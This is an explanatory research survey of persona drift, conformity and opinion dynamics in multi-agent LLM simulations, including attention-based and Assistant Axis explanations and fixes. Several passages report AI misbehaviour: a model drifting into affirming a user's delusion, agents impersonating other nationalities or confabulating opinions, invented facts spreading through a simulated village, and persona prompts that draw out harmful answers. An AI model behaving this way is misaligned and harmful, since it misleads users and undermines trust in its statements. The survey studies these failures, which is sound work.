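Speaking first can also be a disadvantage. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three agents with personas plan a trip and vote on one another's proposals. When their preferences conflicted, the agents accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. Kikuta suggests that later speakers could use what the others had already said they wanted. When preferences were aligned, speaking order made no significant difference. An agent may benefit from going first when it wants the others to adopt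 its answer and from going later when it needs to find a compromise.

### Why the effect faded in one study and lasted in the other

The political debates lasted longer than the quizzes, but the extra rounds alone probably do not explain why the order effect faded. When Batra and colleagues ran question-answering debates for twelve rounds, 94–99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous by the end, and few agents were still changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents ended with their initial option in 92–97% of cases. If an agent writes its first answer after reading the others, speaking order can shape that answer, and later rounds may do little to change it.

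One of Xu and colleagues' published debates shows this. The question is what determines the standard dimensions of a machine key, a small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Working alone, the strong model correctly chooses the diameter of the shaft. When it speaks last, it reads that two weak agents chose the thickness of the key and immediately agrees with them. Its own answer never enters the transcript, so no agent can return to it.

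A persona may prevent this kind of loss. Bandaru and colleagues' Republican had an assigned political position that did not depend on what the others said, whereas the strong agent in the quiz had no position to defend. Xu and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. When they told the strong agent to be disagreeable and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence, its influence when speaking last rose by 9.55 percentage points, nearly half of the 21 points it lost by not speaking first. In the debate about the machine key, the disagreeable agent kept its answer, and both weak agents adopted it in the next round.

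The closing statements offer another explanation. Bandaru and colleagues found that announcing the end of the debate changed the agents' final attitudes, and that Republican agents in particular moved towards the Democrats. If the announcement brings out the model's default opinions, it could remove the differences caused by speaking order, whatever the personas contain. Comparing the six orders in the last round before the announcement would show whether the effect of speaking order had already disappeared.

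The measurements also differ. A seven-point scale can show a gradual return to an earlier view, but a majority vote turns a small early advantage into a win or a loss.

### A design for three agents

Researchers can keep order from distorting their results by counterbalancing, which means running the simulation in different orders so that no agent always has the same place. Kikuta ran each meeting three times and rotated the agents through the seats, so everyone spoke first once. But rotation doesn't change who follows whom. If Ruth speaks before Omar and Omar before Lena, Omar always follows Ruth, whoever starts. With three agents, six orders are enough to vary both the first speaker and the sequence.

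Suppose the researcher runs the Mill Street meeting 20 times in each order, or 120 times in all. After each meeting, the researcher uses a probe to ask Ruth to rate her support for the closure from 1 to 7. The averages below are invented.

| First speaker | Ruth → Omar → Lena | Ruth → Lena → Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Omar | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Lena | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

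Ruth's support for the closure is 1.4 points higher when Omar opens the meeting than when she does. The direction in which the turns pass changes it by only 0.2 points.

To report how much order matters overall, the researcher compares the variance between orders with the variance between runs of the same order. The six averages have a variance of 0.404. Suppose that the ratings within one order have a variance of 1.2. Chance alone would then give averages of 20 runs a variance of 1.2/20 = 0.06, which has to come off:

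Variance due to order = 0.404 − 0.06 = 0.344

Share due to order = 0.344 / (0.344 + 1.2) ≈ 22%

Each order needs repeated runs because, with one meeting per order, the researcher could not tell an effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating only one order is not enough. If all 120 meetings began with Omar and followed the first sequence, Ruth's average would be about 4.0 with a standard error of only 0.1 (√(1.2/120)), but it would be 0.8 above the average over all six orders.

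With ten agents there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the researcher would have to draw a random one for each run and record it. If the agents write simultaneously, the researcher would also have to randomise and record the order in which each agent reads the others' messages. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), for example, describes shuffling five agents' opinions before another agent read them. The order of the answer options in a probe can also affect the answer, so the simulation in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) randomised whether "Yes" or "No" came first.

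Counterbalancing corrects the average over many runs, but the first speaker may still sway any single meeting. The researcher should therefore also report each round's averages separately for each first speaker. If the gap between Ruth's ratings closes by round ten, the first speaker affected only how the discussion began, but if it stays at 1.4, the choice of first speaker helped decide the outcome.

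## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments described so far varied a model's input and scored its output. With an open model, researchers can also record and alter its internal calculations. This work has produced two explanations of persona drift. One is that the system prompt loses influence as the text after it grows. The other is that the model's internal state moves along a line with the helpful assistant at one end.

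### How attention works

To write a token, a model draws on the tokens before it through components called attention heads. Each head compares the current position with every earlier token and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. When Ruth is halfway through the sentence "My flour comes by van", one head might put most of its weight on the mention of vans in her persona.

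If αₜᵢ is the weight on token i once the context is t tokens long, and vᵢ is the information the head takes from that token, then

Head output = Σ αₜᵢvᵢ, summed over i = 1 to t

Because the weights add up to 1, more weight on one part of the context means less on the rest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, used this to measure how much attention goes to the system prompt. If the system prompt is S tokens long, its share is

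π(t) = Σ αₜᵢ, summed over i = 1 to S

A share of 0 means the head ignores the system prompt, and 1 means it ignores everything else.

### Eight rounds of self-chat

To establish that agents drift, Li and colleagues first gave each of two copies of Llama-2-70B its own system prompt and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. They drew the prompts from a set of 100, which covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice answers, facts to remember and characters. One agent might have to reply only in French while the other had to sound joyful.

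To test the French speaker in round five, the program replaced the fifth message from the speaker's partner with a probe, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the speaker answer it. A few lines of code then scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French. Using code instead of a model judge avoided the errors that such judges make.

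In 200 conversations, the agents followed their own instructions less and less and their partner's more and more, though they had never read the partner's instructions and could only have picked them up from its messages. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better than Llama, but its adherence still fell by 10%. Li and colleagues removed the partner's system prompt and concluded that a competing instruction did not cause the drift. However, the partner still wrote half of the text, so it could have caused some of the drift. Only one of the five kinds of prompt concerned character, so the results apply more directly to rules such as "reply in French" than to a persona like Ruth's.

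### A share that falls in steps

The simplest explanation for the system prompt losing attention is dilution. If an attention head weighted all tokens equally, a 200-token prompt would get 10% of the attention in a 2,000-token context and 1% in a 20,000-token context. The share would fall smoothly as the context grew, regardless of who wrote the added text. A 100-token reply by the agent would lower it from 10% to 9.5%, and a 100-token message from its partner would then lower it to 9.1%.

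Li and colleagues measured a differently shaped curve when they tracked one attention head in Llama-2-7B, a smaller model, over 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of the head's attention stayed almost level while the agent was writing and dropped sharply after its partner had written. If other heads behave the same way, a persona would lose more attention in a ten-agent meeting, where about 90% of the text comes from other agents, than in a two-agent conversation of the same length. Nobody appears to have measured this in a group.

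Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the steps. A model represents each token as a vector, and they assume that the system prompt's vectors lie within a narrow cone. In a simplified model, they prove that text the agent writes stays approximately within that cone, while outside text can widen it. However, their proof that the cone grows to fill the whole space requires at least four random tokens per dimension. Llama-2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so it would need more than 32,000 tokens, but its context window holds only 4,096. Real messages are also not random, so the proof suggests a possible reason for the steps but does not establish it.

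The researchers say they observed drift and declining attention together but did not show that one caused the other. They also measured drift and attention in different models. Training Llama-2-7B to be a chat assistant increased the attention it gave to the system prompt but did not stop the decline.

### Split-softmax

If declining attention causes drift, raising it should reduce drift. Li and colleagues tested this with split-softmax, which changes the weights in every head just before the head uses them. A number k between 0 and 1 sets the strength, with smaller values having more effect:

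New weight on a system prompt token = αₜᵢ × π(t)ᵏ / π(t)

New weight on any other token = αₜᵢ × [1 − π(t)ᵏ] / [1 − π(t)]

The system prompt's share becomes π(t)ᵏ, and the weights still add up to 1. With k = 0.5, the new share is the square root of the old one. For the 200-token prompt under even attention, this gives:

| | 2,000 tokens of context | 20,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Share before | 10% | 1% |
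| Share after | 31.6% | 10% |
| Weight on each prompt token | × 3.16 | × 10 |
| Weight on each other token | × 0.76 | × 0.91 |

With split-softmax, the prompt gets the same share of attention in the longer context as it would get in the shorter one without the method. Its share still falls as the context grows, but roughly threefold instead of tenfold.

The method needs no retraining because it alters a calculation while the model runs and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Researchers need access to that calculation, so they can use the method with an open model such as Llama, but not with a model they can reach only by sending it text.

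Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods in Llama-2-70B. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the partner's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. To measure any loss of general ability, they asked the agent questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, partway through a conversation.

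With all three methods, stronger settings made agents follow their instructions better but lowered their exam scores. For the same drop in exam score, split-softmax kept agents at least as close to their instructions as the other two methods. When the researchers set all three to lower exam scores by about the same amount, split-softmax did better than repetition in the early rounds and worse in the later ones. Later rounds matter more in a long simulation, but repetition takes up space in the context window. The comparison used only five system prompts, in 20 ordered pairs.

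### Why a successful boost is not proof

Agents drifted less with more attention on the system prompt. This gives the attention explanation some support, since equal drift would have counted against it. But extra attention might help an agent follow an instruction even if something other than lost attention had weakened the instruction's effect.

Later work shows that such a boost can help even when there is no decline to reverse. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant B to the attention scores of instruction tokens, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by eᴮ. They tested the boost on 15 tasks in which a query came straight after the instruction, and it did as well as or better than the instruction alone.

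When the boost was too strong, the model neglected the query. In the Mill Street meeting, Ruth might then stay opposed without taking in Lena's news that the street would close only after the deliveries. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) report in *Spotlight Your Instructions* that they avoided such losses by adjusting the boost as the model writes, but Guardieiro and colleagues found that this method also made answers less relevant.

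A better test includes a control that boosts something else by the same amount. Xiang (2026) did this with small models in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. An α of 0 means the trace of the prompt does not fade, while an α of 1 means it fades as fast as the prompt's share of attention would if attention were spread evenly over all tokens.

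The table gives α for a late layer of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters. Xiang's boost grows with the length of the text to cancel the dilution that would occur if attention were spread evenly. The control applies an equally strong boost to the start of the text that follows the prompt. The last column gives the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

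| Boost | α | Difference after ten times as many tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 4.5 times smaller | – |
| On the following text | 0.53 | 3.4 times smaller | +10.3% |
| On the prompt | 0.25 | 1.8 times smaller | +16.1% |

Boosting the prompt preserved much more of the difference than the control did, so the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the model. This is stronger evidence that dilution makes a prompt fade than the evidence from split-softmax. However, the prompts were ordinary sentences and the text after them was unrelated encyclopaedia passages, so information from the prompts was of little use to the model.

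Xiang also tested behaviour, using a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had to answer only in French while a user asked in English for successive chapters of a story. Without a boost, 78% of conversations stayed in French for all eight turns. With boosts that grew as the context did, 84% or 91% stayed in French, depending on the strength of the boost. With constant boosts of the same average size, the figures were 84% and 88%. If the decline in attention were the main problem, a boost designed to offset it should have done clearly better than a constant one. But with 32 conversations per condition, none of these differences is statistically significant.

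### What the attention share leaves out

A head can also put a lot of weight on a token and take very little information from it. Many heads do this with the first token of the context, which researchers call an attention sink. That token is usually part of the system prompt or right next to it, so some of π(t) may be weight that conveys nothing about the persona. Xiang found that, in fully trained models, attention weights were a misleading guide to how much of the prompt survived. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that a token's effect generally depends on both its weight and the information the head takes from it.

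A model that fails to follow an instruction may still be able to retrieve it. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions word for word in 61% of cases and came close in most of the others, yet it often failed to follow them. This resembles the behavior of the story characters who described themselves accurately in interviews but did not act accordingly.

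A persona can also persist after its prompt has lost influence, because the agent has already expressed it. When Xiang let models write freely, the prompt's language could still be identified from the text after 512 tokens, but its details, wording and genre could not. Text that started in French stayed in French because each new sentence followed the language of the previous ones. If Ruth is blunt in the first few rounds, her own lines may keep her blunt later. This fits the experiment in which agents who swapped histories behaved like the previous owners.

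### The Assistant Axis

Attention to a system prompt can't explain drift in models without one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied such drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that would show how far a model was from its default behaviour.

They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost and leviathan, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts. A judge discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining answers, which gave one vector per role. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

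v = average activity as the assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles

The model's position on the axis at any moment is the projection of its activity onto v, and a higher value means it is closer to the assistant. As a check, Lu and colleagues calculated the direction along which the role vectors differed most, without specifying where the assistant was. This direction ran roughly from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and was similar to v in all three models.

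Pushing the models' activity along the axis also changed their behaviour. Qwen normally gave its own name even when the prompt cast it as a debugger. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push made some models' replies mystical and theatrical.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near the assistant role when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

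The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. This may be too strong, because a message about grief, for example, usually follows earlier messages about grief. The effect attributed to the latest message could therefore be an effect of the whole conversation. Sending the same message after different conversations would separate the two effects.

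### Putting a limit on the movement

To keep a model near the assistant, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. They call the method activation capping, although it works as a floor. If h is the model's activity at one layer and τ is the minimum, the program replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 5. At position 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At position 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the program adds 2v and the position rises to 5. Like split-softmax, this method needs access to the model's internals but no retraining.

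The researchers applied the limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set it at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, which was close to the assistant's average position. They then tested the models on prompts that use a persona to draw out harmful answers. The limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They reported the best of the many combinations of layers and limits they tried, so the same settings might do somewhat worse on new tests.

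The evidence that the limit prevents drift over a conversation is thinner, and comes from replaying a few conversations with the same user messages. In one, Qwen had gradually come to support a user's delusion about a conscious AI, telling the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the limit in place, it answered cautiously and suggested healthier behaviour. The model's position on the axis cannot count as evidence that the limit prevents drift, because the method keeps that position from falling.

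### When the wanted persona is a character

Lu and colleagues wanted the model to remain the assistant. Simulations usually have the opposite problem, because their characters tend to revert to the assistant's default behaviour. A floor on the Assistant Axis would therefore make it harder for the model to stay in character as Ruth.

Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from its assistant persona, and requests for explanations moved it back. After several explanations, it was within the assistant's normal range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had complied with earlier unethical requests. This is only one conversation, but it suggests why models drifted out of fictional characters faster when given practical requests.

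In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the assistant inside the characters using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into simpler components, or features, that often correspond to recognizable ideas. In Gemma-3-4B, personas such as an English teacher or a factory robot shared many features with the assistant, while characters in stories that the model narrated shared very few. Strengthening certain features could bring back the assistant after a persona had started to speak.

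This suggests that an agent told "You are Ruth" is partly the assistant from the start. A model that wrote the whole town meeting as a story might therefore behave less like the assistant than one that spoke as each participant in turn, though Danilov and colleagues did not test this. Few of the features that bring out the assistant passed their selection process: eight in an early layer, five in a middle layer and two in a late one.

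Pushing a model away from the assistant's role is not enough to make it behave like a particular person. Jeong and colleagues tested this using the direction inside the model that separates the user's role from the assistant's. Most assistant-like traits, such as being cooperative and rational, lie towards the assistant's end. When Qwen 3.5 9B played a struggling mathematics student without a detailed profile, pushing it towards the user's role raised its similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, but also exaggerated the struggle. Real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages, while the simulated student did so in 39% without the push and 57% with the strongest push.

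When the prompt described an individual student's writing style, the same push lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20, because the model acted more like a typical user and less like that student. Reversing Lu and colleagues' limit, so that an agent could not move too close to the assistant, would be gentler because it would act only when the agent reached the limit. It would still not specify which character the model should play, so it would have to be combined with the persona.

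### What the two explanations predict

The explanations are compatible, since the model could attend less to the persona while the assistant's defaults pull the agent away from it. But they lead to different predictions about which simulations will fail.

| | Declining attention | Pull along the Assistant Axis |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Personas weaken as text accumulates, especially text by others | Length matters little if the subject stays the same |
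| Topic | The subject makes little difference | Practical requests draw agents towards the assistant, and emotional or philosophical talk draws them away |
| Persona | Longer descriptions last longer | Characters unlike the assistant have further to fall |

Xiang's measurements support the prediction about length, but only for small models and mostly for internal states rather than behaviour. Li and colleagues' results agree with the prediction but cannot separate the effect of length from the partner's influence. In the long coding sessions, models shifted early and then changed little. This is not evidence against the prediction, because the persona that changed was the model's default rather than one described in a system prompt.

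The prediction about topic has better behavioural evidence. Fictional characters faded faster during practical requests even after researchers accounted for token counts, which dilution alone would not explain. Coding is a difficult case for the Assistant Axis, however. Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to the assistant, while Ding and colleagues found that real coding sessions made many models answer questions about themselves less like an assistant. Lu and colleagues measured internal activity in chats of up to 15 turns, and Ding and colleagues examined answers after long agent sessions, so the two results may concern different changes.

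Researchers have hardly tested the predictions about personas. The story characters that stayed stable had long descriptions, as declining attention would predict, but their replays were also short, which could also explain the stability. Researchers could test the Assistant Axis prediction by comparing Ruth, a blunt baker, with Lena, a careful town treasurer. Lena resembles the consultants and evaluators near the assistant's end of the axis, so she should keep her role longer than Ruth. Lena would be hard to score, because she might sound almost the same if she lost her persona and became the assistant.

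## Records of group discussions and simulated communities

In a group, an agent can contradict facts that other agents have established, as Omar did when he changed Lena's £40,000 to £90,000. If the others repeat his figure, the mistake can persist after the conversation ends. Researchers often look for such failures by reading transcripts and logs after a simulation. They can see from these records that an agent changed, but to find out why, they usually need a control run in which the same agents go through the same steps without the discussion.

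### Five agents with national personas

Baltaji and colleagues gave each GPT-3.5 agent a nationality and asked it questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent first answered in private, and the researchers dropped agents whose answers did not fit the survey results for their country. Groups of five then discussed the question until one agent asked to stop, and a chat manager reported the group's answer. Each agent then answered again in private.

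In one published debate, the Italian agent opposed Ukraine's membership, both in private and in front of the group. The other four agents supported it. When asked again in private, the Italian agent supported it too. Baltaji and colleagues call this peer influence because the agent's private opinion changed. Their stricter test of conformity would be met only if the agent supported membership during the debate but opposed it in both private interviews.

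In this study, an agent confabulates when its final opinion matches neither its first answer nor anything said in the discussion. For example, an agent would be confabulating if it privately had a "somewhat favourable" opinion of India, heard only "very favourable" opinions from the others, and then reported a "very unfavourable" one.

Impersonation can mislead other agents in the group. An early version of *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) includes a debate about India in a group with no Russian or Chinese agent. The Nigerian agent begins one message with "As a Russian agent", and the Indian agent thanks the "Russian agent" for its perspective. The Nigerian agent next speaks as a Chinese agent and brings up border disputes, and the Vietnamese agent replies to the points "raised by Chinese agent".

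In the revised paper, 46% of agents who had been alone in their opinion gave a different private answer after a debate, and 88% of those switched to the group's answer. These figures may overstate the pressure from the majority, because 31% of the agents in the four-person majorities also changed their answers, as did 15% of agents in groups that had agreed from the start. A lone dissenter may also have given an unusual answer by chance, and might have returned to a more common one if asked again.

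The figures for conformity in the strict sense are hard to use. According to the paper's text, lone dissenters who kept their private opinion expressed a different one in the debate about half the time, but the table gives 73%. The table also gives a higher rate, 84%, for agents in unanimous groups, who had no opposing majority to give in to.

Having an ally made little difference to whether agents kept a minority opinion. After a debate, 54% of lone dissenters kept theirs, compared with 56% of those in a minority of two. In Solomon Asch's experiments, by contrast, people resisted a majority much better when one other person shared their view. The size of the majority may matter more in other tasks, since *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that it affected conformity on reasoning problems, as did the model and the length of the interaction.

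### Did debating make the personas less stable?

Baltaji and colleagues ran the discussions with two sets of instructions, one asking the agents to collaborate and the other telling them to defend their own perspective and counter the others' arguments. The early paper reported that personas were less stable under the second set, and called this counterintuitive. When agents impersonated another nationality, it was usually one that nobody in the group had but that the previous message had just mentioned. Debate may have led to more impersonation by bringing up more countries, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

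The revised paper reverses the result.

| Measure | Early: debate | Early: collaboration | Revised: debate | Revised: collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with impersonation | 3.12% | 0.26% | 0.018% | About 0.5% |
| Final opinions that were confabulated | 15.59% | 8.85% | 1.1% | 1.64% |
| Lone dissenters who kept their opinion | 46.5% | 56.5% | 54.1% | 48.7% |

On all three measures, debating made agents less stable in the early version and more stable in the revised one. The revised abstract still states that debate instructions increase inconstancy, but anyone who cites the study as evidence for this is relying on figures that the revision replaced. The paper also gives the rate of impersonation in debates as 0.018% in the results but as one in 2,000, or 0.05%, in the discussion.

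### Partisans who became moderate without an opponent

The agents with national personas might have been moving towards the group or towards the model's default opinion. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these two possibilities by changing who took part. They generated 40 Republican and 40 Democrat personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, told only "You are an American", represented the model's default. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and the program kept these ratings out of the transcript.

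In the main experiments, which used GPT-3.5, the default agent barely changed its position, while the partisans drifted towards it. On every topic except immigration, the default agent's position was close to the Democrat's, so the Republican moved the most. Most of the change came in the first round, with little after the third.

The partisan agents drifted in the same direction when the default agent was absent, even when a Republican talked only to another Republican. Pressure from an opponent therefore can't explain the drift. Like-minded people often become more polarised when they talk to each other, and Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England where this happened in groups made up only of Labour or only of Conservative supporters.

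To test whether the model's bias was responsible, the researchers changed that bias. They asked a partisan agent 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the small open model Mistral 7B on the resulting 2,000 examples. They then repeated the debates with the original personas. After training on Republican answers, all the agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect.

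The experiment is good evidence that a model's bias affects the opinions its personas express. It is weaker evidence that the bias moves agents towards the default as they talk, because the training changed the model behind every agent, including the partisans. The agents could have started the new debates with different opinions and then drifted for some other reason. The researchers also did not question the partisans repeatedly without a debate, so they might have moderated somewhat without one.

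### How much agents change on their own

Later studies included this missing control and found that agents can change a great deal even when nobody influences them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed, the program asked each one again under several conditions, always starting from the same first answer. The copies changed 37% of their answers when asked only to reconsider, and 47% when they also saw which answers the others had chosen.

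A study that didn't also have agents reconsider alone might have attributed the whole 47% to the group. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone and switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. Of the changes agents made after seeing the others' answers, 39% met this test.

The size of this baseline depends on the model and the wording. On the same set of questions, reconsidering alone changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's. In a separate test of GPT-4o, asking it to answer again changed 9% of its answers, while asking it to reconsider changed 17%. Researchers therefore cannot estimate conformity in another study by subtracting 37% from its results. These agents also had no personas, and personas might have made them less likely to change their answers.

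Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, ran a similar control with personas and more recent models. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. Five had personas strongly in favour, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity, and five had personas strongly against. After each round, every agent answered six questions, which the researchers combined into a score from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). In the control, the agents answered the same questions 20 times and could see their own earlier scores, but neither wrote nor read messages.

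| Model | Average change alone | Average change in discussion | Still on assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

Every agent stayed on its assigned side when there was no discussion, but 40% of Claude Opus 5's agents left their side after one. Half of those crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended exactly in the middle. All of the agents run by GPT-4.1, the oldest model in the table, stayed on their sides, so newer models are not necessarily more stable in a group. Each result comes from only three to five discussions. The study does not establish whether the agents who changed sides had heard a good answer to their objections, as Ruth does when Lena tells her about the delivery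 hours.

The no-discussion control mattered even more for agents with milder personas. With Claude Opus 5, the spread of the ten scores (their standard deviation) fell from 0.47 to 0.16 during the discussion, but it also fell to 0.14 without any discussion, so the agents would have converged anyway. With GPT-4.1, the spread rose from 0.47 to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it, so discussion did bring those agents together.

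### Converging on each other or on a fixed point

If agents converge because they influence one another, their opinions should end up somewhere between those they started with, as they do in classical models of opinion change. In the DeGroot model, each person moves part of the way towards their neighbours' opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back towards the person's own starting opinion. Both models average opinions, so nobody can end up outside the initial range.

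In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) looked for agents whose probabilities move outside the range the group started with. Three agents received a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for possible diseases. For five more rounds, each reread its own answer and one neighbour's, then revised its probabilities. In one run, the agents' probability for COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any of them had started with.

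To explain such a rise, the researchers add a hidden anchor, a point that attracts an agent whatever its neighbour thinks. If xᵢ is agent i's probability for a disease, xⱼ its neighbour's, and bᵢ the anchor, then

xᵢ(next round) = xᵢ + α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + βᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ)

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and βᵢ the strength of the anchor's. Suppose an agent gives COVID a probability of 0.60, its neighbour gives 0.70, and the anchor is at 0.95. With α = 0.3 and no anchor, the agent would move to 0.63 and could never pass 0.70. With an anchor of strength 0.34, the average the researchers estimated for Llama-3.1-70B, the agent moves to 0.60 + 0.03 + 0.119 ≈ 0.75 in one round.

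A formula with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits the data it was fitted to better, so Pokharel and Dantu tested the formulas on runs they had not used for fitting. The R² scores in the table measure how well each formula predicts the change in opinions from round to round. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average change, and a negative score means they are worse than that.

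| Model | Runs in which the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the initial range | R², DeGroot | R², hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | −0.94 |

The researchers acknowledge that the anchor clearly improved predictions only for Llama. They also inferred the anchor from the answers and did not look for it inside the model.

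Even Llama's result has another possible explanation. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis may reasonably become 80% sure when a colleague independently agrees. The agents were copies of one model, so their agreement was weaker evidence, but they might still have treated it as confirmation. The group would then have raised their confidence above the initial range without any fixed point. A control in which each agent reread only its own answer would help to separate the explanations. If confidence rose just as much, the neighbour could not be the cause.

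Studies of opinions have also produced mixed results. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), five agents with different initial opinions talked for 20 rounds. The Friedkin–Johnsen model described most of the language models tested reasonably well, but not Mistral Large. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that the same formula fitted GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 best in discussions of electric vehicles. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, a formula that pulls agents towards one common point fitted best in four of five runs, with the point at −0.29, mildly against subsidies. When the topic was a four-day working week, a different formula fitted Gemini best. Whether agents converge on each other or on a fixed point therefore seems to depend on the language model and the topic.

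### A village where everyone collaborates

In a simulated community, agents meet in changing pairs and carry what they have heard into the next conversation. The best-known example is Generative Agents, a village of 25 characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using GPT-3.5. *Cohesive Conversations* (Chu, Chen and Nakayama, 2024) examined the log of one simulated day, which contained 290 dialogues of more than one line. Individual dialogues often looked fine, but comparing them revealed repetition, inconsistency and invented facts.

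Eddy, for example, is a music student working on a composition, but in a conversation with Giorgio, who studies mathematical patterns in nature, he is researching language patterns in Shakespeare's plays. Jennifer tells John that she isn't interested in politics, but John later tells Giorgio that she is running for mayor. Giorgio has no reason to doubt this, and it can enter his memory and shape what he tells others. Chu and colleagues warn that the simulated agents can come to accept an invented fact as true in this way.

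Phrases also spread between agents, with "collaboration" appearing in more and more conversations. By the end of the day, all the agents were collaborating with others. Agents who had more conversations tended to vary less in what they said to different people.

The share of dialogues with factual errors or inconsistencies also rose during the day, and was highest in the final tenth. Chu and colleagues attribute this to errors spreading from one dialogue to the next. However, a late dialogue has more previous dialogues to conflict with, sometimes over 50. The checking program searched these for the most likely contradictions before GPT-4 scored the dialogue, so it could have found more conflicts late in the day even if agents were no more likely to make mistakes.

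### Correcting a line before others hear it

Chu and colleagues designed a method to catch such errors before they enter the record. Omar's claim that the town has £90,000 can illustrate its three steps: screening, diagnosis and regeneration.

Screening checks the line Omar is about to say for possible problems. One check compares it with all earlier lines to find close repetitions. Another reduces the new line and past dialogues to short facts, such as "town – has – £90,000" and "town – has – £40,000", and compares them using a small model trained to recognise contradictions. A third looks for claims about people outside the conversation and has the language model rate from 1 to 10 how likely each claim is to be invented.

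In the diagnosis step, the language model reads the suspicious line with the relevant earlier dialogues, rates how serious the problem is, and gives a reason. If the line concerns an absent character, the model receives information about that character and assesses whether they would agree with the claim. John's statement about Jennifer should fail this check.

If the problem is serious enough, the program adds the criticism to Omar's original prompt and has the model regenerate the line. It runs the same checks on each new line and repeats the process until no criticism remains or it reaches its limit.

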